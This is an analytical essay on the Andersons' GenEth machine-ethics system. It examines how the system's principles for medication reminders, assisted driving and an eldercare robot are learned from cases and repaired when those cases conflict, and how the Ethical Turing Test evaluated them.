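These three cases were enough to recover the duties from the earlier medical work. The reminder dilemma needed only the degrees −1 and +1 for autonomy, without the +2 that MedEthEx used only for accepting a fully autonomous refusal.

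**Case 4** involves the silent patient, and its entries for benefit and autonomy match those in Case 2. This time, the user resolves the contradiction by adding a new duty, interaction, on which notifying gets +1 and not notifying gets −1.

The final principle is:

Δharm ≥ 1

or Δinteraction ≥ 1

or Δbenefit ≥ 3

or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δinteraction ≥ −1)

### Checking the final principle

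The table below shows the results of testing the four tuples and their reversals against every clause. For the last clause, it lists the duty whose bound a tuple fails to meet.

| Tuple | Harm clause | Interaction clause | Benefit clause | Last clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: (2, 0, −2, 0) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails on autonomy | Accepted |
| Case 2: (0, −2, 2, 0) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Accepted |
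| Case 3: (0, 4, −2, 0) | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails on autonomy | Accepted |
| Case 4: (0, 2, −2, 2) | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails on autonomy | Accepted |
| Case 1 reversed: (−2, 0, 2, 0) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails on harm | Rejected |
| Case 2 reversed: (0, 2, −2, 0) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails on autonomy | Rejected |
| Case 3 reversed: (0, −4, 2, 0) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails on benefit | Rejected |
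| Case 4 reversed: (0, −2, 2, −2) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails on interaction | Rejected |

The principle would still accept Cases 1 to 3 and reject their reversals if any of the interaction differences assumed to be zero were positive. A negative difference would be a problem, because the reversed case would then pass the interaction clause.

Each case satisfies exactly one clause, so one can trace every clause to a single verdict. That makes the principle easy to explain, but each clause is based on only one example. The interaction clause, for instance, ignores benefit, so the system would notify the overseer about a silent patient even if the medicine offered no benefit, yet the only silent patient the user considered stood to benefit from it.

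The principle is more decisive than the two-case driving principle, under which each of two actions was often preferable to the other. In the published medication cases, if one action has degree +1 on a duty, the other has −1. If this always holds and notifying always has degree −1 on autonomy, there are 12 possible profiles, because harm is either at stake or not, the benefit is nil, small or considerable, and interaction is either missing or not. The principle selects exactly one action in each profile. It favours not notifying in only two, where no harm is at stake, interaction is not missing, and the benefit is small or nil.

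Those clear answers depend partly on the mirrored degrees. Anderson and Anderson want future versions to handle actions without this symmetry and actions that the system could postpone. For example, it might be better to delay a notification than to decide immediately whether to send it, but a system whose only options are sending and never sending cannot represent a delay.

The interaction duty does not appear consistently in the Andersons' later work. Their healthcare paper lists interaction among the features of the medication domain, but gives only the duties for harm, benefit and autonomy, with the three-clause principle from before Case 4. By calculation, the overseer would not be notified in Case 4 under that principle. In a hypothetical scenario in the paper, a resident ignores a robot's second reminder, and the robot fetches a nurse because the resident will soon be in much pain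 without the medicine. Harm alone can justify that decision, so the scenario does not show whether the resident's silence matters in itself.

### When only a new feature will help

If the user kept the verdict in Case 2, the system needed a new feature. A wider range lets the user record how much better one action does on a duty, but it does not change which action does better. Not notifying had a degree of −1 on benefit, and notifying had +1. On a scale from −2 to +2, the degrees might have become −1 and +2, or −2 and +2, and not notifying would still have done worse.

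The condition for a fitting principle implies that learning cannot succeed until the preferred action scores higher than the alternative on at least one duty. Widening the range of a duty on which it scores lower never makes it score higher.

If five duties all favoured notifying, widening all five ranges would still leave not notifying without an advantage, so the argument against a wider range doesn't depend on the number of duties. Anderson and Anderson give a narrower reason for ruling it out, which is that Case 2 involved only one duty.

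Equal degrees need more care because a coarse scale can hide a real difference between two actions. In Case 4 of the 2014 driving example, a bale of hay is ahead and another vehicle is so close behind that braking suddenly would cause a crash. Taking control gets −1 on preventing a collision, and leaving the driver in control gets −2. If the range had stopped at −1, both actions would have received −1. A wider range can separate actions like these, but not actions that really are equal on a duty.

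Even in the driving case, no check required the wider ranges. With every degree confined to −1, 0 or +1, Case 4's tuple would have been (0, 0, −2, 0, 2), for collision, lane, autonomy, speed and imminent harm. Case 6, in which a driver is about to hit a person, has the same tuple, but the verdict in both cases is to take control, so they would not have conflicted. The ethicist widened the ranges to describe Case 4 more accurately, so a change in degree, like a new feature, doesn't require a conflict.

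Medication Case 2 had no hidden advantage of this kind. The medicine would only make the patient more comfortable, so harm gave no reason to prefer not notifying, and benefit favoured notifying. GenEth could determine that it needed another feature and that this feature had to favour not notifying, but not what the feature was. Any duty that favoured not notifying would have passed the check. The user identified it as respect for autonomy from their understanding of the case.

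The question that led to autonomy also depended on the user correctly refusing to confirm a duty to minimise benefit. If the user had confirmed it, not notifying would have scored +1 on that duty and notifying −1. The preferred action would have led by 2, the plausibility check would have passed, and GenEth would not have asked about anything else.

### Why interaction was a choice

Case 4 in the medication dialogue, the silent patient, passed the plausibility check on entry because notifying did better on benefit. It needed a repair only because it contradicted Case 2, which the user had already entered. It did not contradict Case 1 or Case 3, so without Case 2 GenEth would not have asked about interaction. If the user had entered Case 4 before Case 2, the contradiction would have appeared when they entered Case 2.

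The two tuples, (0, −2, 2) and (0, 2, −2), add up to zero on every duty. A repair has to make the sum positive on at least one duty before any principle can fit both cases. Interaction does this by adding 2 for Case 4 and, on the assumption made above, 0 for Case 2. The user could also have changed the degree of an existing duty or one of the verdicts.

Case 3 and Case 4, the case of the silent patient, both had the tuple (0, 2, −2) when the user entered them, and both contradicted the same earlier case. The degrees of their individual actions also matched. Their recorded representations differed only in the range of benefit, which was ±1 when the user entered Case 3 and ±2 when the user entered Case 4. The user decided that a large benefit differed from a small one in degree, but that silence differed from refusal in kind. The user based both decisions on the verbal descriptions of the patients,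 which GenEth does not use when it compares cases.

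## What decides between a new feature, a finer degree and a changed verdict?

The ethicist decides, and GenEth's calculations do not favour any option. When a new case contradicts an earlier one, the program offers three repairs, which Anderson and Anderson listed in 2013: change a verdict, add a feature, or widen the range of an existing feature. In their 2014 paper, they reason that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in kind or in amount. Their reasoning assumes that the ethicist chose the right degrees, and it doesn't settle whether both verdicts are correct or what the difference is.

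If the degrees were wrong, the ethicist can make a fourth kind of repair by rescoring an action on an existing duty without widening the duty's range. GenEth does not suggest this when it reports a contradiction, although its interface lets users edit cases.

### Repairing the case of the silent patient

Case 4 of the medication dialogue shows how much discretion the ethicist has. The silent patient's tuple for harm, benefit and autonomy was (0, 2, −2), and the verdict was to notify. This conflicted with Case 2, (0, −2, 2), where a patient refused a medicine of equally small benefit.

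The user in the 2013 dialogue kept both verdicts and added interaction, so Case 4 became (0, 2, −2, 2).

Another ethicist might say that silence is not refusal. Not notifying had +1 on autonomy in Case 4, as if it respected a wish, but this patient has not expressed one. She could lower that degree to 0 and leave notifying at −1, because it still brings in a third person without the patient's agreement. The autonomy difference then goes from −2 to −1, and the tuple becomes (0, 2, −1). Adding Case 2 gives (0, 0, 1), so the two cases no longer clash. By calculation, this principle fits all four cases:

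Δharm ≥ 1

or Δbenefit ≥ 3

or (Δbenefit ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ 2)

Case 1, where missing the dose would cause harm, satisfies the harm clause, and Case 3 satisfies the clause for large benefits. Case 4 satisfies the clause under which a small benefit is enough if the loss of autonomy is at most one step. Case 2 satisfies the last clause, and no reversed case satisfies any clause.

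This repair has a precedent in MedEthEx, which graded autonomy by the quality of the patient's decision. The ethicist could express the same idea in different numbers by widening the range, raising the degrees for an explicit refusal to ±2 and leaving those for silence at ±1.

A more cautious ethicist might worry that the patient is silent because he has fainted. If she records that risk as harm, with +1 for notifying and −1 for not notifying, Case 4 becomes (2, 2, −2), and the three-clause principle that GenEth had learned before Case 4 already gives the right answer. This change is consistent with Anderson and Anderson's description of time and probability as "meta-features", which affect the degrees of features but are not features themselves. On that view, the chance that a silent patient is ill belongs in the degree for harm.

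The remaining option is to change a verdict. If the ethicist decides that the system should leave the silent patient alone, Case 4 then has the same tuple as Case 2 and the principle does not change. If she decides instead that notifying was preferable in Case 2, all four verdicts favour notifying. The single clause Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −1 then fits all four cases, and the principle no longer includes autonomy.

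### Cases that separate the repairs

Suppose a patient asked in the morning not to be disturbed and is silent when the reminder comes, with only a small benefit at stake. If the ethicist has added interaction as a feature, the tuple for notifying is (0, 2, −2, 2), the same as in Case 4, so notifying is preferable. If she has instead changed how silence is scored on autonomy, the morning's request counts as a wish to respect, and the autonomy difference returns to −2. The tuple is then (0, 2, −2), the reverse of Case 2, so not notifying is preferable. In each version, every principle that fits the four cases must give that answer, whichever clauses the program selects.

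The ethicist who recorded a risk of harm would probably agree that the system should not notify, since the request explains the silence. She and the ethicist who rescored autonomy would differ over another patient, who has made no request and doesn't answer. The system can see that he is awake and well, so the risk of harm disappears and the tuple is again the reverse of Case 2.

| Silent patient, small benefit | Interaction added | Silence rescored on autonomy | Silence recorded as a risk of harm |
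|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else known (Case 4) | Notify | Notify | Notify |
| Asked earlier not to be disturbed | Notify | Do not notify | Do not notify |
| Visibly awake and well | Notify | Notify | Do not notify |

The published dialogue stops at Case 4, so it has no verdict on either new patient. A verdict would not rule out any of the repairs outright. Suppose the ethicist decides that the system should leave alone the patient who asked for quiet. If interaction is recorded as a feature, this verdict contradicts Case 4, but she can widen the range of autonomy to ±2 and give the request the higher degree. If she is consistent, she will do the same for the explicit refusal in Case 2. Cases 2 and 4 then no longer contradict each other even without the interaction feature, so the feature that the user added to separate them is redundant.

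If the verdict were the opposite, the ethicist who rescored autonomy would have to say that a request made in the morning has lapsed by the time of the reminder. That may be true, but she would be saying it to fit the verdict, whereas the principle that includes interaction implied that verdict in advance.

### Why the program cannot recognise a wrong feature

GenEth does not use the name of a feature in its calculations. Suppose the reminder in Case 4 came on a Tuesday and the other three reminders came on other days. If the user had entered "notifying on a Tuesday" instead of interaction, with the same degrees, Case 4 would still have been (0, 2, −2, 2), and the program would have learned the same four clauses with only the feature's name changed.

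The arithmetic rules out some features. If the differences in two cases add up to zero or less on every recorded duty, a new duty removes the contradiction only if its own two differences add up to more than zero. A feature that favours notifying equally in both cases cannot do that. For example, "Gives the overseer something to do" would add +2 to Case 4 and −2 to Case 2, which sum to zero. But any feature that favours the preferred action in one case and makes no difference in the other will work, whether or not it matters morally, so the program cannot detect that a feature is wrong.

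In the extreme case, the ethicist adds a feature called "is the right action". The preferred action always gets +1 on it and the other action gets −1, so every positive tuple has a 2 for this feature and every negative tuple has −2. The single clause Δrightness ≥ 1 then fits all the cases, and would fit them even if the ethicist had chosen the verdicts by tossing a coin. The feature passes the plausibility check because the preferred action always scores higher on it. It also makes harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction redundant.

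Yet this feature explains nothing, because nobody can score a new case on it without already knowing the verdict. Few ethicists would enter it under that name, but a feature called "appropriateness" or "professionalism" could have the same problem, and be harder to notice, if its degrees always followed the verdict.

Interaction is a better feature than that, because an observer can tell whether a patient answered without having any view about what the system should do next. It also appears in at least one design after Case 4. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a system that uses GenEth and lists a duty to minimise non-interaction beside duties concerning harm, good and autonomy. That suggests the feature was useful elsewhere, but it is not independent evidence that silence matters in its own right, because the later design may have taken the feature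 from the earlier one.

### Why simplicity is not enough

An obvious remedy is to prefer the repair that needs the simplest principle. For each repair, the table gives the calculated minimum number of duties, clauses and lower bounds that a principle needs to fit the four medication cases. The count leaves out bounds that exclude nothing.

| Repair | Duties | Clauses | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add interaction | 4 | 4 | 7 |
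| Rescore silence on autonomy | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Widen autonomy for refusals | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Record silence as a risk of harm | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Change the verdict in Case 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Change the verdict in Case 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Add "is the right action" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Simplicity counts against interaction, which needs an extra duty and saves no clauses or bounds. But it also favours giving up a verdict over explaining it, and the useless feature is the best of all by this measure. A preference for simple principles can help to choose only between features that are already acceptable on other grounds.

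### Defining features before using them

Requiring features to be defined without mentioning the verdict would rule out "is the right action" as a feature. MedEthEx had such definitions for its degrees, and Anderson and colleagues helped users apply them by giving the system a set of linked questions about the case for each duty. The user's answers led to a degree or to a request for more information. The 2013 paper assigns the degrees +1 and −1 to interaction but does not define them.

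An independent definition can also change a verdict. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reject the claim that notifying the overseer violates the autonomy of the patient in Case 2. They define a violation as interference with another person's action plan, which is an action that the person has decided to take for coherent reasons. The patient may prefer that the overseer not find out, but a preference is not an action plan. Notifying the overseer could violate his autonomy if it led the institution to withdraw privileges he planned to use, unless he had given informed consent to the rule for withdrawing them.

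If the ethicist adopted this definition and gave both actions in Case 2 the same degree on autonomy, the tuple would be (0, −2, 0). The case would fail the plausibility check, and GenEth would prompt for another feature in favour of not notifying. If the ethicist could not find one, they would have to change the verdict. Case 4 would then contradict no other case, and the user would have had no reason to add interaction as a feature.

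Hooker and Kim's definition seems too narrow. Telling a supervisor about a competent adult's small refusal can be disrespectful even if it disrupts none of the adult's plans. Still, their objection shows that a definition is useful because people can dispute it before anyone knows which verdicts it will support.

Hooker and Kim also suspect that the Andersons adjust degrees to get the answer they want. They imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager and sends her to prison to raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, they argue, the violation of her autonomy must count as −10,001 to outweigh the gain, but with one shareholder, −2 would be enough. This arithmetic does not apply to GenEth, which does not add duties together. A clause that requires the preferred action to score higher on autonomy, and sets no bound on benefit, would protect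 the manager however many shareholders gained, without any change to her score.

The suspicion behind the example is harder to answer. Hooker and Kim quote the Andersons' 2011 chapter, which says that ethicists' intuitions supplied both the degrees and the preferred actions, so the same people controlled both the inputs and the outputs being fitted. In the GenEth dialogue, the user scored interaction after learning which two cases that feature had to separate.

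Blind scoring would remove that opportunity. One person would define interaction and its degrees. Others, who did not know the verdicts or which cases had clashed, would then score all four cases. If they scored notifying higher than the other action on interaction in Case 4 but not in Case 2, the feature would have passed a test it could have failed. An irrelevant feature such as "notifying on a Tuesday" would pass as well, so blind scoring shows only that a feature is present, not that it matters ethically. Testing that requires verdicts on new cases, such as the one about the patient who asked for quiet.

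Even a scorer who does not know the official verdict may have an opinion about what the system should do, and that opinion could influence how they score a feature such as respect for autonomy. Nurses who answered factual questions might be less influenced by such opinions than ethicists, whose judgments may also be unstable. A machine that acts on the principle provides a further check because it has to score each feature without an ethicist's verdict.

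### One duty or many

The freedom to rescore also affects the dispute over whether ethics rests on one duty or several. In 2009, Anderson and Anderson hoped that the number of duties emerging from the dialogue would settle it.

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, argue that one duty is enough. Their theory is satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. It is hedonistic because, on their view, only happiness is good in itself. Satisficing means choosing an action that is good enough, even if a better one is available. They count an action as good enough if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy. They hold that human beings have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties as human beings.

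Lucas and Comstock criticize EthEl, the Andersons' earlier system for the care of the elderly, and imagine a rival called HedonMed. HedonMed does not treat autonomy as a separate duty. Feeling in control of one's life is a large part of living well, so a serious violation of autonomy will usually reduce welfare too much to be acceptable. Lucas and Comstock claim that their theory gives the same verdict as a duty-based one in the Andersons' health-care case.

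A monist, who accepts only one basic duty, can also fit the four GenEth cases. Suppose that avoiding the harm in Case 1 is worth 4 units of welfare, the large benefit in Case 3 is worth 4, and the small benefit in Cases 2 and 4 is worth 1. Notifying against an explicit refusal lowers welfare by 2 units, while notifying when the patient has said nothing doesn't lower it. Notifying then produces 2 more units of welfare than not notifying in Cases 1 and 3, 1 more in Case 4, and 1 fewer in Case 2. All four verdicts follow from the clause Δwelfare ≥ 1.

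If a later case does not fit, the monist can revise the welfare scores assigned to it. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* leaves plenty of room for this, because HedonMed's calculations include how people will react to its decisions. If a recommendation would seem so inhumane that everyone involved would agree to switch the system off, that counts decisively against making it. Experts' disapproval of an action can therefore enter the welfare calculation and bring the result back into line with their verdict.

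The number of duties that emerges from a dialogue therefore cannot settle the dispute, because the same verdicts are compatible with one duty or many. A monist can reduce any list to one duty by folding every consideration into welfare, and a pluralist can add duties without ever creating a clash between cases. If two cases' values on some duty already sum to more than zero, adding another duty doesn't change that sum.

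This elasticity is a weakness in monism too, because a welfare score that is adjusted whenever a verdict requires it only restates which action is right. To avoid that, the monist has to measure welfare independently of the verdicts. Lucas and Comstock think it may be possible to quantify such things, and they point out that patients can rate their pain from 1 to 10 when a doctor asks. But once the measure is fixed, it may give answers that ethicists reject.

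The Andersons' case for several duties relies on answers of that kind. Anderson and Anderson explain in the 2011 chapter that their utilitarian program used only likely future consequences and left out rights and what people deserve for their past behaviour. Two actions could produce equal happiness while only one kept a promise or gave someone what he had earned. If ethicists consistently preferred that action, an independent measure of welfare would show no difference between the two, and a second duty would be needed to explain the verdict. This is a better argument for pluralism than the number of duties a dialogue has produced.

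This argument persuades only those who trust the verdicts. The Andersons say that Ross's theory allows "needed exceptions", and Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question. They argue that a theory should determine whether an exception is needed, and that common judgments about exceptions may be mistaken. Lucas and Comstock expect HedonMed to diverge from EthEl as it gathers more information. As they understand EthEl, it never overrides a fully autonomous refusal, whereas HedonMed would on rare occasions, when the patient's welfare required it. The MedEthEx patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds is a natural test case. A monist must either claim that he is better off dying with his convictions respected or reject the ethicists' verdict.

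Lucas and Comstock's criticism is less accurate about how EthEl decides. They describe it as adding up each action's degrees and choosing the higher total, which would treat harm, benefit and autonomy as amounts of a single quantity. The Andersons' systems compare the duties separately, and the MedEthEx cases show that no set of positive weights could replace that comparison. Monism could still be right, since a monist can reject the Andersons' degrees and score welfare afresh. But the monist would need a new account of how much each refusal matters, because adding up the existing numbers won't work.

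For now, keeping the duties separate is more practical. If Case 2 is recorded only as a welfare lead of 1, a reader can't tell that the patient's wishes outweighed his comfort. Separate degrees show this, and they let a critic dispute one degree without reopening the rest. Lucas and Comstock agree that a machine should start by making decisions consistent with Ross's duties, because the information and technology that their own theory needs are not yet available.

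## How much has the dialogue discovered, and what has it missed?

Only two features, interaction and respect for autonomy, came from prompts in the two dialogues that the Andersons published case by case in 2013 and 2014. Both were in the medication-reminder dialogue.

MedEthEx had already used autonomy, and Anderson and Anderson ran the medication dialogue partly to see whether GenEth could recover the old features. This was a sensible way to test the method, but the people answering the program's questions already knew what it was supposed to find. Interaction is the only feature in these dialogues that both came from a prompt and was missing from the Andersons' earlier medical systems. They chose the case of the silent patient to show that GenEth could extend the old principle, so they may well have expected the conflict that followed.

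### Cases and features in five domains

The Andersons have also used GenEth for search and rescue, for a robot that helps care for an elderly person, and for MedEthEx's dilemma about patients who refuse treatment, which they call treatment reconsideration. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from both the 2014 paper and the 2018 account of the robot's duties.

| Domain | Cases entered | Features | Features named after a failed check |
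|---|---|---|---|
| Medication reminders | 4 | 4: harm, benefit, autonomy, interaction | 2: autonomy, interaction |
| Assisted driving | 6 | 5: collision prevention, staying in lane, autonomy, speed limit, imminent harm | 0 |
| Treatment reconsideration | 4 (inferred) | – (MedEthEx used 3) | – |
| Search and rescue | 3 (inferred) | – | – |
| Eldercare robot | At least 10 (inferred) | 7 | – |

The inferred numbers for treatment reconsideration and search and rescue come from a chart of test results in the 2014 paper, which marks the questions that repeat training cases. The chart marks four questions for medication and six for driving, matching the number of cases in the published dialogues. It marks four for treatment reconsideration and three for search and rescue, but these could be undercounts if the test left out some training cases.

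The eldercare figure comes from the robot's principle, which has ten clauses. GenEth adds a new clause only when the existing ones don't cover a case, so there must have been at least ten cases.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated and a physical version of the robot. Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, put the Andersons' program into a Nao, a humanoid robot just under two feet tall. The robot chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient to take medicine, engaging with the patient, warning that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer, and looking for a task.

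Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, list seven duties for the robot and report that the project's ethicist developed them with GenEth:

- honour commitments
- maintain readiness
- minimise harm to the patient
- maximise good to the patient
- minimise non-interaction
- maximise respect for autonomy
- maximise prevention of persistent immobility

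*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* gives the number of features as eight but names only these seven. The eight is almost certainly a mistake, since the same seven appear in the slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) and in the newspaper report *Personal robots are coming into your home* (Graham, 2018).

According to Graham, the robot started with three duties, concerning harm, good and autonomy, and the Andersons later expanded the list to seven. Non-interaction had already appeared in the medication dialogue. The other three additions closely match the robot's tasks. Reminding a patient about medicine honours a commitment, charging the battery maintains readiness, and engaging with a patient who has not moved for a while prevents immobility. A designer could have taken all three from the robot's job description, without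 any conflict between cases, so the longer list is weak evidence that the dialogue discovered them.

The seven features are also very different in kind. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* contrasts readiness, which is mostly about how much charge the robot has, with the far more abstract idea of good. Michael Anderson defended including such practical matters when he told Graham that a robot is always in an ethical situation, even if it is only wasting battery power when it could be charging. That seems right, because a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone. But that reason makes readiness valuable as a means to other goods on the list, so a list of seven features doesn't show that seven separate things matter in eldercare.

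### The six driving cases and their principle

The driving dialogue is easier to assess because Anderson and Anderson give every case and degree. The tuples below list the preferred action's lead on preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. The last column lists the clauses of the final principle that each case satisfies.

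| Case | Situation | Verdict | Difference tuple | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object ahead; the driver moves into a clear lane | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | The driver goes in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) | 3 |
| 4 | Bale of hay ahead and a vehicle close behind; the driver can't change lanes and starts to brake | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) | 2 and 3 |
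| 5 | The driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | 4 |
| 6 | Person ahead; the driver can't change lanes and has not begun to brake | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | 3 |

Under the final principle, an action is preferable if it satisfies at least one of these clauses, where Δharm is its lead on preventing harm:

1. Δlane ≥ 1
2. Δcollision ≥ 1
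3. Δharm ≥ 1
4. Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1
5. Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1

The fourth clause has a bound on harm because of the hospital case. Slowing that driver down would be better for keeping to the speed limit but worse by 2 for preventing harm, so the clause does not support taking control. In the Andersons' paraphrase, a system should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

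The 2014 paper assigns Case 1 to the fourth clause and Case 5 to the fifth, but under the clauses as printed, Case 1 belongs to the fifth and Case 5 to the fourth. Case 1 has no lead on speed, so it cannot satisfy the fourth clause, and Case 5 trails by 2 on autonomy, so it fails the fifth. The Andersons may have copied the clauses in a different order from the one on GenEth's screen. The mistake doesn't change any verdict, but a machine that used these labels to explain its actions would give the wrong justification.

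### Which driving features the cases need

We can test whether the verdicts depend on a feature by deleting it from all six cases and checking whether any principle can still fit them. The results below are calculations.

| Feature deleted | Case that fails the plausibility check | What remains in favour of the preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Collision prevention | None | Every case still has a reason |
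| Staying in lane | Case 2 | Nothing; it trails by 2 on autonomy |
| Driver's autonomy | Case 1 | Nothing; the two actions are equal |
| Speed limit | Case 5 | Nothing; it trails by 2 on autonomy |
| Imminent harm | Case 6 | Nothing; it trails by 2 on autonomy |

The verdicts therefore need four of the five features, or others with the same numbers. If the ethicist had forgotten any of these four, the plausibility check would have failed as soon as they entered the case shown in the table. GenEth could then have prompted them for the missing feature.

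No verdict depends on collision prevention. The two actions differ on it only in Case 4, where taking control also scores 4 higher on preventing harm. Every value in Case 4's tuple is at least as high as the matching value in Case 6's, so any principle that accepts Case 6 must also accept Case 4, and Case 4 added no constraint once the ethicist had entered Case 6.

The collision clause is left over from an earlier stage of learning. After four cases, GenEth needed a clause for Case 4 and chose Δcollision ≥ 1. By calculation, Δharm ≥ 1 would have worked just as well and would have left collision out of the principle. GenEth looks for cases about duties that the principle does not mention. Because the arbitrary choice put collision in the principle, the duty looked covered, and GenEth no longer had a reason to request a case that would test it.

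Collisions can still be morally relevant. The Andersons use "collision" to mean damage to vehicles, which explains why both actions in Case 6 get 0 on collision prevention even though the car is about to hit a person. Suppose a driver is about to scrape an empty parked car at walking pace, with nobody at risk, and the ethicist thinks the system should take control. With a full difference in collision prevention, the tuple is (2, 0, −2, 0, 0). Without the collision feature, the only difference is the loss of autonomy, so this one case would make the feature necessary.

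### How much six cases settle

After Case 5, the degrees for collision, speed and harm run from −2 to +2, which allows nine differences for each duty. The degrees for lane and autonomy run from −1 to +1, which allows five. This gives 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 possible difference tuples. The six cases and their reversals directly fix 12 of them.

The form of a principle extends the six cases' answers to other tuples, because clauses set only lower bounds. A principle that accepts a tuple must also accept every tuple that is at least as high on all five duties, and one that rejects a tuple must also reject every tuple that is at least as low on all five. By calculation, the six cases therefore determine the answers for 3,290 tuples, or 18%. The learning procedure determines the other 14,935, mainly by keeping clauses as general as the cases allow.

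For many combinations of duty differences, the principle gives no preference. The possible combinations form 9,112 pairs of opposites, excluding the one in which the actions tie on every duty. The principle accepts both members of 6,497 pairs, or 71%, so each action counts as preferable to the other. Many of these combinations may never occur on a road. In all six published cases, for example, taking control is 2 worse for autonomy. But even among the combinations with a difference of 2 on autonomy, the principle accepts both members of 2,575 out of 3,645 pairs, also 71%.

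Some of these undecided combinations would matter a great deal. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver steers towards a fence to avoid her. If the system took control and kept the car in its lane, it would save the car but hit the child. Taking control does better at preventing collisions and staying in lane, so it satisfies the first two clauses. Leaving the driver in control does better at preventing harm, so it satisfies the third, and under the principle each action is therefore preferable to the other.

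Liao and colleagues say that if each of two actions satisfies some clause when compared with the other, neither is ethically preferable, and there is no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. In the example of the child, that would make hitting her as acceptable as damaging a fence. No ethicist gave that verdict. The principle leads to it because none of the six cases pits preventing harm to a person against preventing a collision or staying in lane.

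Adding one more case would fix the problem without a new feature. If the ethicist entered the example and preferred to leave the driver in control, its tuple might be (−2, −2, 2, 0, 2). GenEth would then have to restrict the lane and collision clauses to exclude cases where the other action was much better at preventing harm.

The eldercare principle has a more serious gap, because it gives a definite answer that looks wrong. Its first clause accepts an action that leads by at least 2 on preventing persistent immobility, if it is not too far behind on honouring commitments and doing good. Liao and colleagues explain that the clause does not limit how far the action can fall behind on the remaining duties, which include preventing harm to the patient. Suppose one action leads by 2 on preventing immobility and the other leads by 4 on preventing harm, with everything else equal. The first action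 satisfies this clause. By calculation, the second satisfies none of the ten clauses, so the principle selects the first.

GenEth raises a bound only to exclude a negative case, so the absence of any limit on harm suggests that no case required one. Immobility may be worth treating as urgent, since a patient who has stopped moving may have collapsed, but then engaging with the patient should also score well on preventing harm.

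It is unclear whether the robot would ever face this choice. The robot works out the degrees of its actions from ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medicine. These give at most 1,024 situations, some of them impossible. The designers could list the possible ones, compute the robot's choice in each, and show the surprising choices to an ethicist. For a robot this simple, checking every situation would be a better safeguard than waiting for somebody to think of the right case.

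### How a missing feature stays hidden

A list of all the possible tuples can reveal untested conflicts between known features, but not a feature that nobody has recorded. Suppose a police officer waves a driver out of the lane on an empty road. This case has the same values as Case 2 on all five recorded duties, so under the principle the system should take control and steer back into the lane. The combination is among the 3,290 that the cases have settled, so nothing would seem wrong until an ethicist entered the case with the verdict that the system should leave the driver in control. GenEth would then report a contradiction, and the ethicist could add a duty to follow an officer's directions.

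GenEth's requests for new cases can help, but most concern features it already has. After six driving cases, all five duties appear in the principle and the ethicist has preferred each action at least once, so the remaining requests are for new combinations of duties. Collision never appears in a clause with another duty, and such a request might lead the ethicist to the example of the child and the fence.

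GenEth can look directly for a difference that the recorded features miss only by asking for a case that contradicts an earlier one. It could show the ethicist the numbers from Case 2 and ask for a situation with the same numbers but the opposite verdict. But the ethicist would have to think of the police officer unaided, because GenEth can specify the numbers for such a case but has no information about roads with which to construct one.

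Features that always occur together are even harder to discover. In all six published driving cases, taking control gets −1 on autonomy and leaving the driver in control gets +1. Suppose the ethicist's real reason for leaving a driver in control was that a sudden handover to an automatic system is dangerous. A duty to avoid handovers would have had the same degrees as autonomy in every case, so it would have led to the same principle. If the ethicist had entered both duties, deleting either one would not have changed any verdict, so one of them would have looked redundant.

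A case in which respecting autonomy requires a handover would distinguish the two features. For example, a tired driver on an empty road might ask the system to take over. If the actions are otherwise equal, a principle based on autonomy must favour taking control, because the tuple is the same as in Case 1, while a principle based on avoiding handovers must favour leaving the driver in control. GenEth could not identify the importance of this example from the six cases, because it had no record that autonomy and handovers were different.

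The medication cases have the same weakness. Notifying the overseer gets −1 on autonomy in all four, so autonomy cannot be separated from anything else that notifying always involves, such as taking up the overseer's time. A case in which the patient wanted the overseer to know that he had refused his medicine would separate the two.

### What the Ethical Turing Test measured

Anderson and Anderson evaluate GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which they say was inspired by a 2000 article by Allen, Varner and Zinser. Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine was intelligent by comparing its answers with a person's. The Andersons compare a machine's choices in ethical dilemmas with an ethicist's. The machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match, but they do not say how many would be enough.

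The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, treatment reconsideration, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions repeated training cases. Five ethicists took the test, including the one who had worked on the project, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) matched the system's.

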